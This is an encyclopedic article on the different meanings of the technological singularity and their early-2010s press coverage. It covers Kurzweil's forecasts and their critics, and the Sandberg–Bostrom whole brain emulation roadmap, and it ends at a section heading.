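# Public perception of the technological singularity in the early 2010s

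## Three ideas that shared the name "singularity"

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technology, usually through the creation of intelligence greater than a human's, changes human life in ways no one can predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual name in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book. Between about 2008 and the end of 2014, it spread from mailing lists and blogs to magazine covers and films. Some of the new audience heard of it as a promise of immortality, some as a threat of machine takeover, and others as a joke about programmers who had found a religion.

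People who argued about the singularity in the early 2010s often meant different things by the word. Some meant that technological progress keeps speeding up. Others meant a limit to prediction, because nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours would do. Still others meant a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature, including the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people took the word to mean.

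### The word from von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir, and because Ulam was paraphrasing, it is unclear which of them chose the word. Later writers have still given it considerable weight. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, treats it as von Neumann's "canonical definition".

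The feedback loop has a separate origin. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good (1959) said that people could set a sufficiently good machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) stated the argument in the form that is usually quoted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the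 last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often stop before that proviso, as Sandberg's does. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. Good did not use the word "singularity" in this argument.

Vinge linked the word to superhuman intelligence. By his own account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he wrote a short piece for the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He thought von Neumann had meant a future that was unknowable because technology had grown so advanced, whereas his own was unknowable because technology had produced something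 smarter than people.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that spread the term, was written for a NASA symposium and contains all three ideas. First, Vinge expected the steady improvement of computer hardware to lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Second, he expected this intelligence to create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Third, he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly already felt "an opaque wall across the future". His argument needed all three ideas, so it is not surprising that his readers did not distinguish between them.

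The metaphor added to the confusion. Vinge (2005) later explained, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity fails, without anything necessarily becoming infinite, and that in physics it is a place where the rules change. Many people still took the word to imply infinity, and Sandberg complains that they dismissed the whole subject as unphysical for that reason. The comparison with a black hole is also awkward, because the singularity itself lies at the centre, while the event horizon, the boundary light cannot escape from within, hides the inside from an observer.

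Kurzweil (2005) shifted the emphasis again, defining the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition mentions neither a superhuman machine nor a loss of foresight, but Kurzweil added both in a set of questions and answers about the book, predicting that nonbiological intelligence would redesign itself in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people could no longer follow. Journalists used whichever part of this account suited them. An April 2011 *New Yorker* article credited Kurzweil with a singularity that consists simply of artificial intelligence (AI) becoming as strong as humankind.

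### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a core claim and a much bolder strong claim. Yudkowsky was a theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that worked on the safety of future AI.

The core claim of **accelerating change** is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim is that the curves are smooth and typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. A levelling-off would refute the core claim, and there are ordinary reasons to expect one. Sandberg gives the logistic equation X′ = r(K − X)X, in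 which X is what people know, K is everything there is to know, r is a growth rate and X′ is the speed at which X grows. The curve looks exponential while X is small, then flattens towards K. Someone who sees only the early part cannot tell which curve it is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recalls a famous 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population and reached infinity in 2026. The strong claim is even easier to refute, since a few badly missed dates would be enough.

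The **event horizon** school, which Yudkowsky identifies with Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technological progress so far. Its core claim is that smarter minds would make a future different in kind from anything in our experience. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you could play chess at its level.

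It is hard to say what could refute the core claim before smarter minds exist. The strong claim already looks false. In Yudkowsky's own example, a weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict, very reliably, that Deep Blue will win. Vinge seems not to have held the strong version consistently. His 1993 essay discusses at some length how a "Post-Human era" might treat people, and by 2005 he was describing what lies beyond the transition as "less knowable/predictable than before", a much weaker claim.

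Good and Yudkowsky himself represent the **intelligence explosion**. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim adds a condition borrowed from nuclear fission, that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred.

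An average that stays below one would refute the strong claim, and Thorstad thinks there is reason to expect that, because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Chips kept improving at the old rate only because firms put vastly more labour and money into the work. This supports his view but does not settle the matter, because the loop, if it exists, would supply the extra labour. Sandberg notes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental work can be copied. It remains unclear whether the supply of artificial researchers would grow faster than the problems get harder.

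Yudkowsky mainly complained that people mixed the schools together. He wrote that their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing curves past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. The forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should depart from the old curve once researchers think at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

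The second conflict can be expressed mathematically. Sandberg discusses a growth equation for knowledge, X′ = gXᵖ, where g is a constant and p measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With p equal to 1, knowledge grows exponentially, by a steady percentage each year, so a forecaster can extrapolate it as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With p above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If knowledge starts at 1 and g is 0.1 a year, the exponential curve reaches about 2.5 after nine years, while the curve with p equal to 2 reaches 10. A year later, the exponential is at 2.7 and the other curve has reached infinity. Some economists rule out values of p above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg answers that a model can fit well for a time and then stop applying, and that the infinity is a sign that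 some abrupt change is coming.

Yudkowsky does not spell it out, but the intelligence explosion conflicts with the event horizon, because the claim that a self-improving machine will rapidly become more intelligent until it reaches physical limits is itself a prediction about a mind smarter than ours. The conflict mattered in practice because a group that hopes to design a safe superintelligence has to believe that some facts about its behaviour are knowable in advance. The Singularity Institute wrote that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted to work out how to make the consequences good. It also suspected that AI was a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster chips would not solve it. This view conflicted with the reasoning from hardware curves that much of the public took "singularity" to mean.

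The distinctions did not spread widely. In September 2014, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* went directly from describing machines that design better machines to citing Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, as the usual reason to expect a singularity soon.

### Artificial minds or enhanced humans

Eden, who co-edited a volume of essays and rebuttals on the subject in 2013, instead sorted the meanings by who becomes superintelligent. In one scenario software does, and in the other people do, merging with their technology and leaving disease and ageing behind. Writers usually fear the first scenario and hope for the second. Eden blames the failure to separate them for "endless confusion", and cites a 2014 *Guardian* article that mixed them up.

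In *FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that is far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. It could be a computer, a network or a human brain with extra circuitry. In the same FAQ, he defines uploading as the hypothetical transfer of a mind to a computer by scanning the brain's synaptic structure and running the same computations on a machine. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits. In *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2014) lists eliminating ageing and enhancing human intellect among its central aims.

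Eden's distinction does not correspond to Yudkowsky's. Enhanced humans, like machines, could set off an intelligence explosion by designing better enhancements for themselves. The event horizon, however, depends on the observer's intelligence, so people who grow smarter may be able to predict further ahead. In 2005 Vinge favoured human enhancement partly because it might let researchers keep up with events.

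The pairing of machines with fear and enhancement with hope is only a tendency, and Eden qualifies it with "often" and "usually". I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge passed on a friend's worry that enhanced people would still carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. An upload is hard to classify as either machine or enhancement because it is a human mind that exists as software.

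### Fast progress without self-improvement

Suppose AI overtakes people in every field through the work of human engineers alone, with no machine ever improving another. Is that a singularity?

Sandberg describes a version of this case, which he traces to a sketch by Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. If the least able adult scores 98 on some scale and the most able scores 102, and machines start at 0 and gain two points a year, they stay below everyone for forty-nine years and then pass the whole human range in two. Observers who pay little attention to differences among machines less able than humans would see decades of no progress followed by a leap, although the rate of improvement never changed.

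Yudkowsky's scheme places this case under the event horizon, because it includes minds smarter than ours, but not under accelerating change or the intelligence explosion, because it has no acceleration or feedback loop. Eden's scheme readily places it among the artificial minds, but Eden also holds that every careful account of a singularity combines superintelligence, discontinuity and acceleration, and this case lacks acceleration. Both schemes are useful here, but Yudkowsky's is more so because it shows which arguments still apply. Refuting the feedback loop does not refute this case, and Good's proviso about keeping the machine under control applies in full. Yudkowsky has since come to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce large enough leaps before any self-improvement begins.

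Real cases are likely to be messier, with machines doing part of the work. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops: one in software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to expand chip production as well. The old ambiguity has persisted. When Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described accelerating change, a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. A year earlier he had written that we were already past the event horizon.

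### Organisations with similar names

The organisations were as easy to confuse as the ideas. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013, worked on what it named Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are compatible with human values. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference. Singularity University is a separate teaching organisation that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008 to promote new technologies. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality, in 2009, and AI was a constant topic there. Its entry on the singularity opens with the warning that the term has "a number of different meanings". Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University where Sandberg also worked. Even specialists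 make mistakes about these organisations. Eden at one point calls MIRI the "Machine Learning Research Institute", and Thorstad lists the Singularity Institute and Singularity University together as institutes whose research centred on self-improving AI, which is not an accurate description of the university.

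## Accelerating progress and immortality by 2045

Most people who heard of the singularity around 2010 heard Kurzweil's version. In the *New York Times* article *Merely Human? That's So Yesterday*, Ashlee Vance (2010) wrote that this was most likely the version anyone would meet in the business world. It belongs to the accelerating change school. The press reported in early 2011 that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s, computers to reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade, and the singularity to follow in 2045. Some people in the movement were unhappy with his influence. James Hughes, who ran an institute on the ethics of new technology, told Vance that plenty of people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked" the term.

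### The law of accelerating returns

The argument starts from a graph in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plots how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this increase in the growth rate double exponential growth.

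Kurzweil explains the curve with a small model. Let W be what people know about building computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Together these assumptions give W′ = cW, where c is a constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so that W′ = c·eᵃᵗ·W, where t is time and a is the growth rate of spending. The solution is a double exponential. (Kurzweil prints an incorrect formula that simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.) The model depends heavily on the assumption that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know.

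Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology usually ends when something it depends on runs out. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when the features on a chip would be a few atoms wide. But he argued that each time one technology had stalled, engineers had moved to another, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-shaped curve, but together they sustained exponential growth. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next. These four transitions did happen, but they are a small sample and do not guarantee that a sixth technology will be ready when needed. Gordon Moore himself thought the singularity unlikely ever to occur, according to a Stanford University student project, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

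Computing is also the best case for the law because its progress can be measured in calculations per second. Kurzweil extends the law to technology as a whole, estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Nobody can measure a year of overall progress in a comparable way. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist whom Vance interviewed, divided the number of important innovations by the world's population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. Using American patents per person, he found a peak around 1916. Dividing by population may be the wrong test, because an invention needs to be made only once however many people use it. Still, Kurzweil and Huebner, both with long lists of inventions, reached opposite conclusions, and Vance reports that both get teased about their faith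 in graphs.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected from his curve that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. Enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient, he wrote, and he found copying the brain the most compelling route to the software. Researchers would scan it in thin slices, or later from inside with robots the size of blood cells, and work out its design. In the same essay, he also suggested that engineers could train neural nets, programs loosely modelled on networks of neurons, to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the second decade of the century.

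He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would quickly surpass humans, because electronic circuits are faster than neurons and one machine can copy what another has learned. People would keep up by merging with the machines.

Superintelligent machines with advanced nanotechnology might make immortality possible by curing ageing, or people might move their minds into something more durable than a body. Whether the transferred mind would be the same person is a separate question. A person alive today would only have to survive until then. Kurzweil's father died of heart disease at 58, and by 2011 Kurzweil was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day. The graph of calculations per dollar does little to support the prediction of immortality. Kurzweil expected industries such as medicine and energy to start advancing at the exponential pace of information technology, but for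 medicine this requires a further forecast about biology, because treatments still have to work in the body.

### How the date depends on the growth rate

The table shows the growth in computing per dollar over the 34 years from 2011 to 2045 at three steady rates. It also shows the year in which each rate would produce as much growth as yearly doubling would by 2045.

| Doubling time | Growth from 2011 to 2045 | Year of 17-billion-fold growth |
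|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 17 billion times | 2045 |
| 18 months | about 6.7 million times | 2062 |
| 2 years | about 131,000 times | 2079 |

Kurzweil often pointed out, correctly, that his dates tolerate large errors in the estimate of the brain's capacity. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thought, the hardware needs ten more doublings, which take ten years at his rate. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it stretches the whole schedule. Changing the doubling time from one year to two moves the last column 34 years later.

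Kurzweil's own curve was steeper than any in the table. The formula in his 2001 essay implies roughly trillionfold growth between 2011 and 2045, with the doubling time falling to about eight months. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology was doubling its power every year and would multiply by a billion in 25 years. Twenty-five yearly doublings give only about 34 million, so a billionfold increase also requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. Few readers would have noticed this, since *Time* magazine reported in 2011 that Kurzweil's numbers doubled "every couple of years", the slowest rate in the table.

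### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011) disputed the software half of the argument. They wrote that a singularity might happen one day, but not for a very long time. Faster computers are no use without software to run, and Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

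*Technology Review* published Allen and Greaves's essay, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out its argument step by step. They argued that the necessary software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to accelerate massively, but scientific progress is irregular and cannot be sped up on demand, and an unexpected discovery can force researchers to revise what they thought they had settled. Duplicating a brain would also require understanding it, because a scan is useless unless one knows how the scanned parts behave. AI research seemed to Allen and Greaves to be far from building an equivalent from scratch, and not to be improving exponentially.

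They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quoted their remark that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

The brake contradicts the assumption on which Kurzweil's model depends. If the computing needed for each new piece of knowledge grows in proportion to what people already know, the equation W′ = cW becomes W′ = cW/W = c, and knowledge grows linearly. A weaker brake would give growth between linear and exponential. However, Allen and Greaves were writing about neuroscience and AI, while Kurzweil's equations describe the design of computers, so both could be right.

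Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that October with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that if every structure in the brain were unique, describing its design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design comes from the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that concerning the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times, and that researchers can learn those patterns. He had long cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Critics had calculated from early scanning speeds that the project would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

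The genome figure puts a limit on the length of the instructions, but it is a much poorer guide to how hard it is to work out what they produce, since a short program's behavior can take years to understand. Sequencing the genome is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the people who did it knew what they were looking for and could count how much was left, while nobody can say what fraction of the brain neuroscientists have understood.

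This lack of a measure weakens both sides' arguments. AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves make only qualitative claims, and that slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that researchers will miss a particular date. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) had similarly complained that Kurzweil gave no reason for naming any date except a "vague mantra" of exponential growth.

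Some readers doubted that anyone needed to understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's point about scans addresses this objection. They had less of an answer to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, who thought that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence.

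### From GQ to the cover of Time

The mass media took up Kurzweil's version within about fifteen months. In December 2009, the men's magazine *GQ* put the singularity on its cover, under a picture of the singer Rihanna. According to Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*, the cover line was "It's Almost Here – Now Things Get Really Freaky."

Vance's article on Singularity University followed in June 2010, on the front page of the *New York Times* business section. The university charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course on a NASA campus in California. One evening Google co-founder Sergey Brin joined the class by steering a wheeled robot with a screen for a head. Peter Diamandis told the students he aimed to live 700 years, and when they chuckled, he said he meant it. Most of the executives were more interested in finding their next business venture than in living forever. Vance also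 quoted sceptics, including the journalist Andrew Orlowski, who called the singularity "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship."

The university was pleased to get a long article in the *Times*. In *The New York Times explained*, a reply on the university's blog, Ismael (2010) called the article factually accurate but narrow, and said the programme's real aim was to use accelerating technologies against global problems. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, found the article credulous and agreed with the science writer John Horgan that it was more or less an "enormous puff piece". The journal also reported that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard kept mentioning the article with excitement, simply because it had appeared in the *Times*.

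Two films were circulating at the same time. *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil's life and beliefs, shows him in a chair with a ring of light floating around his head. On a beach at sunset, someone asks what he is thinking, and he says he is wondering how much computation the ocean represents. Kurzweil wrote, produced and co-directed *The Singularity Is Near*, in which a virtual woman named Ramona gradually becomes more human, fights swarms of microscopic robots and takes legal advice from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz.

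National Public Radio's January 2011 report, *The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?*, was more pessimistic. It was mainly about the Singularity Institute and its fear of a superintelligence that did not care about people. The optimistic version reached its largest audience a month later, when Lev Grossman's article *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal* appeared on the cover of every edition of *Time*. *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, joked that a topic on the cover of "stodgy old *Time*" must be either mainstream or finished. By 2013, a headline could use the date without mentioning the singularity, as in *Fortune*'s *This is what the world will look like in 2045*.

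### How Time made the case

In his 2011 article for *Time*, Grossman first takes readers through the argument in very small steps. He writes that computers are getting faster, and that they are doing so at an increasing rate ("True? True."). Still early in the article, he tells readers to expect to find the subject ridiculous. He describes "an intellectual gag reflex" that starts when anyone tries to swallow an idea involving superintelligent immortal cyborgs, and asks readers to suppress it if they can. He says the singularity sounds like science fiction but isn't, "no more than a weather forecast is science fiction."

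Grossman reasonably asks readers not to reject the idea because it sounds odd, and he then promises a sober evaluation. But calling disbelief a reflex makes it seem visceral, when a reader might have good reasons for it. The comparison with a weather forecast is also poor, because anyone can check a forecaster's record against the next day's weather, thousands of times over, and the singularity has no comparable record. Grossman also notes that Google was a founding sponsor of Singularity University, that NASA hosts it and that people are spending a lot of money. These facts show interest in the singularity but are little evidence that the forecast is right.

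He presents life extension the same way, as an idea that "sounds funny at first" but has real science behind it. In his example, Harvard researchers gave ageing mice telomerase, an enzyme that restores the ends of chromosomes, and the mice grew younger. He does not mention that the researchers had engineered the mice to lack the enzyme, so the experiment reversed a defect they had created. It was much weaker evidence about normal ageing than readers would have supposed.

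Grossman's article also presents doubts about the singularity. He compares the atmosphere of the 2010 Singularity Summit to a blend of Davos and a UFO convention, and reports that many people consider the singularity a fantasy or a secular Rapture. He includes the biologist Dennis Bray, who told the summit that living cells can take up vastly more states than electronic circuits. At the end, Grossman concedes that Kurzweil's ideas may one day look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland, but he argues that even if the believers are dead wrong about the future, they are right to take it seriously.

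Grossman's very long article discusses risk mainly in one paragraph. An opening list of possible futures includes the chance that computers "turn on humanity and annihilate us". Later, Grossman reports that Kurzweil admits no one can eliminate the risk, because nobody knows what a highly advanced AI would choose to do. He mentions the Singularity Institute's aim of making AI friendly and adds in his own voice, without elaborating, that bringing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere is "a basic Darwinian error". The next paragraph gives Kurzweil's view that banning the technology would take a totalitarian system and would only drive the work underground. Grossman also quotes I. J. Good on the "last invention" but omits the proviso about control. Readers learned that some people worried, but little about why or what anyone could do besides a ban.

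Time's cover line about man becoming immortal in 2045 combined the year of one Kurzweil forecast with the content of another. The contents page repeats the line and adds that humans and machines are about to merge. In Grossman's article, 2045 is the year in which the artificial intelligence created amounts to about a billion times all the human intelligence alive in 2011. Grossman also writes that people in Kurzweil's future die only if they choose to, but he gives no year for this, and he follows the whole vision with "Or it isn't." In a passage from Kurzweil's 2005 book that The New York Review of Books quotes, 2045 is the date of a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". Kurzweil gave an earlier date for a kind of immortality, telling Vance that most people would be able to back up their brains by the 2030s.

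Other outlets presented the same article in a different tone. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, welcomed the coverage as "generally favorable". In *TIME's report on our robotic future*, The Week told readers that the human species might become obsolete by 2045.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still predicts that computers will reach the human level in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul" singularității*, a Romanian news report. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) reports his own claim that 86 per cent of his forecasts come true, a figure that depends heavily on how the forecasts are scored. In an essay called *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear", that glasses and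 contact lenses would project displays directly onto the retina, and that everyone would have fast wireless connections all the time. By 2009 the wireless connections were well on their way, but the retinal displays were not.

Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 when it launched in late 2022, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ per second in standard arithmetic, which is about 400 times less per dollar than he forecast. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which the card runs about eight times faster, reducing the shortfall to a factor of around fifty. That would put the forecast five or six years behind if computing power per dollar doubles every year, or eleven years behind if it doubles every two.

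The mid-2020s forecast, as *Time* reported it, was wrong, because neuroscientists have not reverse-engineered the human brain. In 2010, Kurzweil had given Myers a later and easier target of understanding the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades, which leaves about four years. Others were more ambitious. The neuroscientist Henry Markram hoped in 2011 to have a complete virtual human brain running in ten years, and in 2013 the European Union granted a billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which *Fortune* described as aiming at the first full simulation. The project ended in 2023 without one. The complexity brake argument has held up well so far for the brain.

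The 2029 forecast looks far more plausible than it did in 2011, when Grossman wrote that AI programs each mastered one narrow task and "don't make conversation at parties." Now a single model converses, writes software and does research mathematics. Ta Nea's *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;* (2026), an article in a Greek daily, says that Kurzweil's forecast is coming true with mathematical precision. That goes too far, since 2029 is still to come and the forecast has more than one meaning. One version says that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so a machine has passed a short version of the test well before the deadline. A much harder version of the forecast says that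 one machine will do everything a person can do, and do it better.

The newspapers that celebrate the forecast report it carelessly. *Ta Nea* describes the law of accelerating returns as a doubling every two decades, a rate that would only about triple computing power between 2011 and 2045. Darren Orf (2026), in a column reprinted by the Croatian paper *Glas Slavonije*, links human-level AI to a trillion operations per second, which is 1/20,000 of Kurzweil's estimate for one brain. RIA Novosti's headline announces the exact date of the end of humanity, although the article is partly about defeating death.

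Progress came roughly on Kurzweil's schedule, but by a route he had ranked second. AI companies trained neural nets on enormous quantities of text, much as his 2001 essay had suggested in passing, rather than copying the brain. His guess that computers would begin to read with understanding in the 2010s was a good one. In Allen and Greaves's terms, the companies built something from scratch, the option the two had dismissed most quickly, and did so without the deep understanding of cognition that they thought essential. Cannon was right that such understanding was unnecessary, although he had brain scans in mind.

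It is harder to say how much credit Kurzweil deserves for the timing. He held that cheap computing would make human-level AI possible around the 2020s, and nobody could have trained these models without it. But computing per dollar grew more slowly than he forecast, and companies made up the difference by spending vastly more than $1,000 on each system. His model included growing expenditure, so the timing was not pure luck, but his date was more accurate than the forecast of computing per dollar behind it.

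Kurzweil's promise, like his date, depended on how machine intelligence would be built. In 2001 he told people not to fear being displaced, because machine intelligence would derive from biological design and civilisation would therefore remain human. This assumed that engineers would copy the brain. Today's models derive from people in the sense that they learned from what people wrote, but nobody took their design from a human brain, and hardly anyone has merged with a machine in the way he meant. Experimental implants let a few people control computers by thought. The molecule-sized robots that are supposed to connect the brain to the cloud, which Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s according to RIA Novosti, do not yet exist.

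## Uploading the mind

Kurzweil had presented uploading as one possible route to immortality, but in popular discussion it often stood for the singularity as a whole. People usually asked a single question, whether someone could put a mind into a computer, but a person could live forever as software only if three things were true. Engineers would have to be able to simulate that particular person's brain. The simulation would have to have experiences, not just act as though it did. It would also have to be the same person, rather than someone new who remembers that person's life.

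### Scan, model, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) was the most detailed plan of the period for uploading a mind. This technical roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where neuroscientists, computer scientists and nanotechnologists discussed what uploading would require. It defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the processes inside a brain as well as its outward behaviour.

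Their plan starts with a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At one byte per point, the images of a whole human brain would take up roughly a billion terabytes.

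Software then turns the pictures into a model. It lines up the slices, traces each fibre from one slice to the next, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and identifies the type of each cell. It also has to estimate from a synapse's appearance how strongly one neuron affects another. A computer then runs the model, updating every part from moment to moment. A simulated body supplies sensations and carries out commands, and it needs simulated surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that convincing surroundings would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power. They worried more about the spinal cord, which stores some learned control of movement, so a person uploaded from the brain alone might spend months more or less paralysed.

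Sandberg and Bostrom argued that to upload a mind, it is enough to know the brain's parts and the rules by which they affect their neighbours, without understanding how the whole brain produces thought. This is much less than the understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

Some of the technology needed for uploading existed in 2008. Electron microscopes could resolve synapses, and neuroscientists had built computer models of single neurons and small circuits. No available method could prepare a whole human brain for imaging with little enough damage, but that looked like an engineering problem. It was less clear whether the images would contain enough information for an upload, because an electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry.

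The plan also assumed that a model can leave out the smallest details. An engineer can copy the logic of a computer chip without tracking its electrons, because small disturbances in the current do not change the result. In turbulent water, however, tiny movements grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation is infeasible if small disturbances in the brain grow in the same way.

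The date when uploading becomes feasible also depends on how detailed the simulation must be. The table gives estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy it. The cautious dates come from extending the price trend for ordinary computers, and the optimistic dates from extending the trend for supercomputers.

| What the model includes | Calculations per second | Cautious date | Optimistic date |
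|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Even the simplest of these models needs fifty times the computing power that Kurzweil attributed to the brain. Most people at the workshop expected one of the first three levels to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the cautious trend, that is true only if someone spends a billion dollars, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049. These dates are estimates of when computers will be powerful enough, not of when anyone will have a scan to run.

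### What a scan can capture

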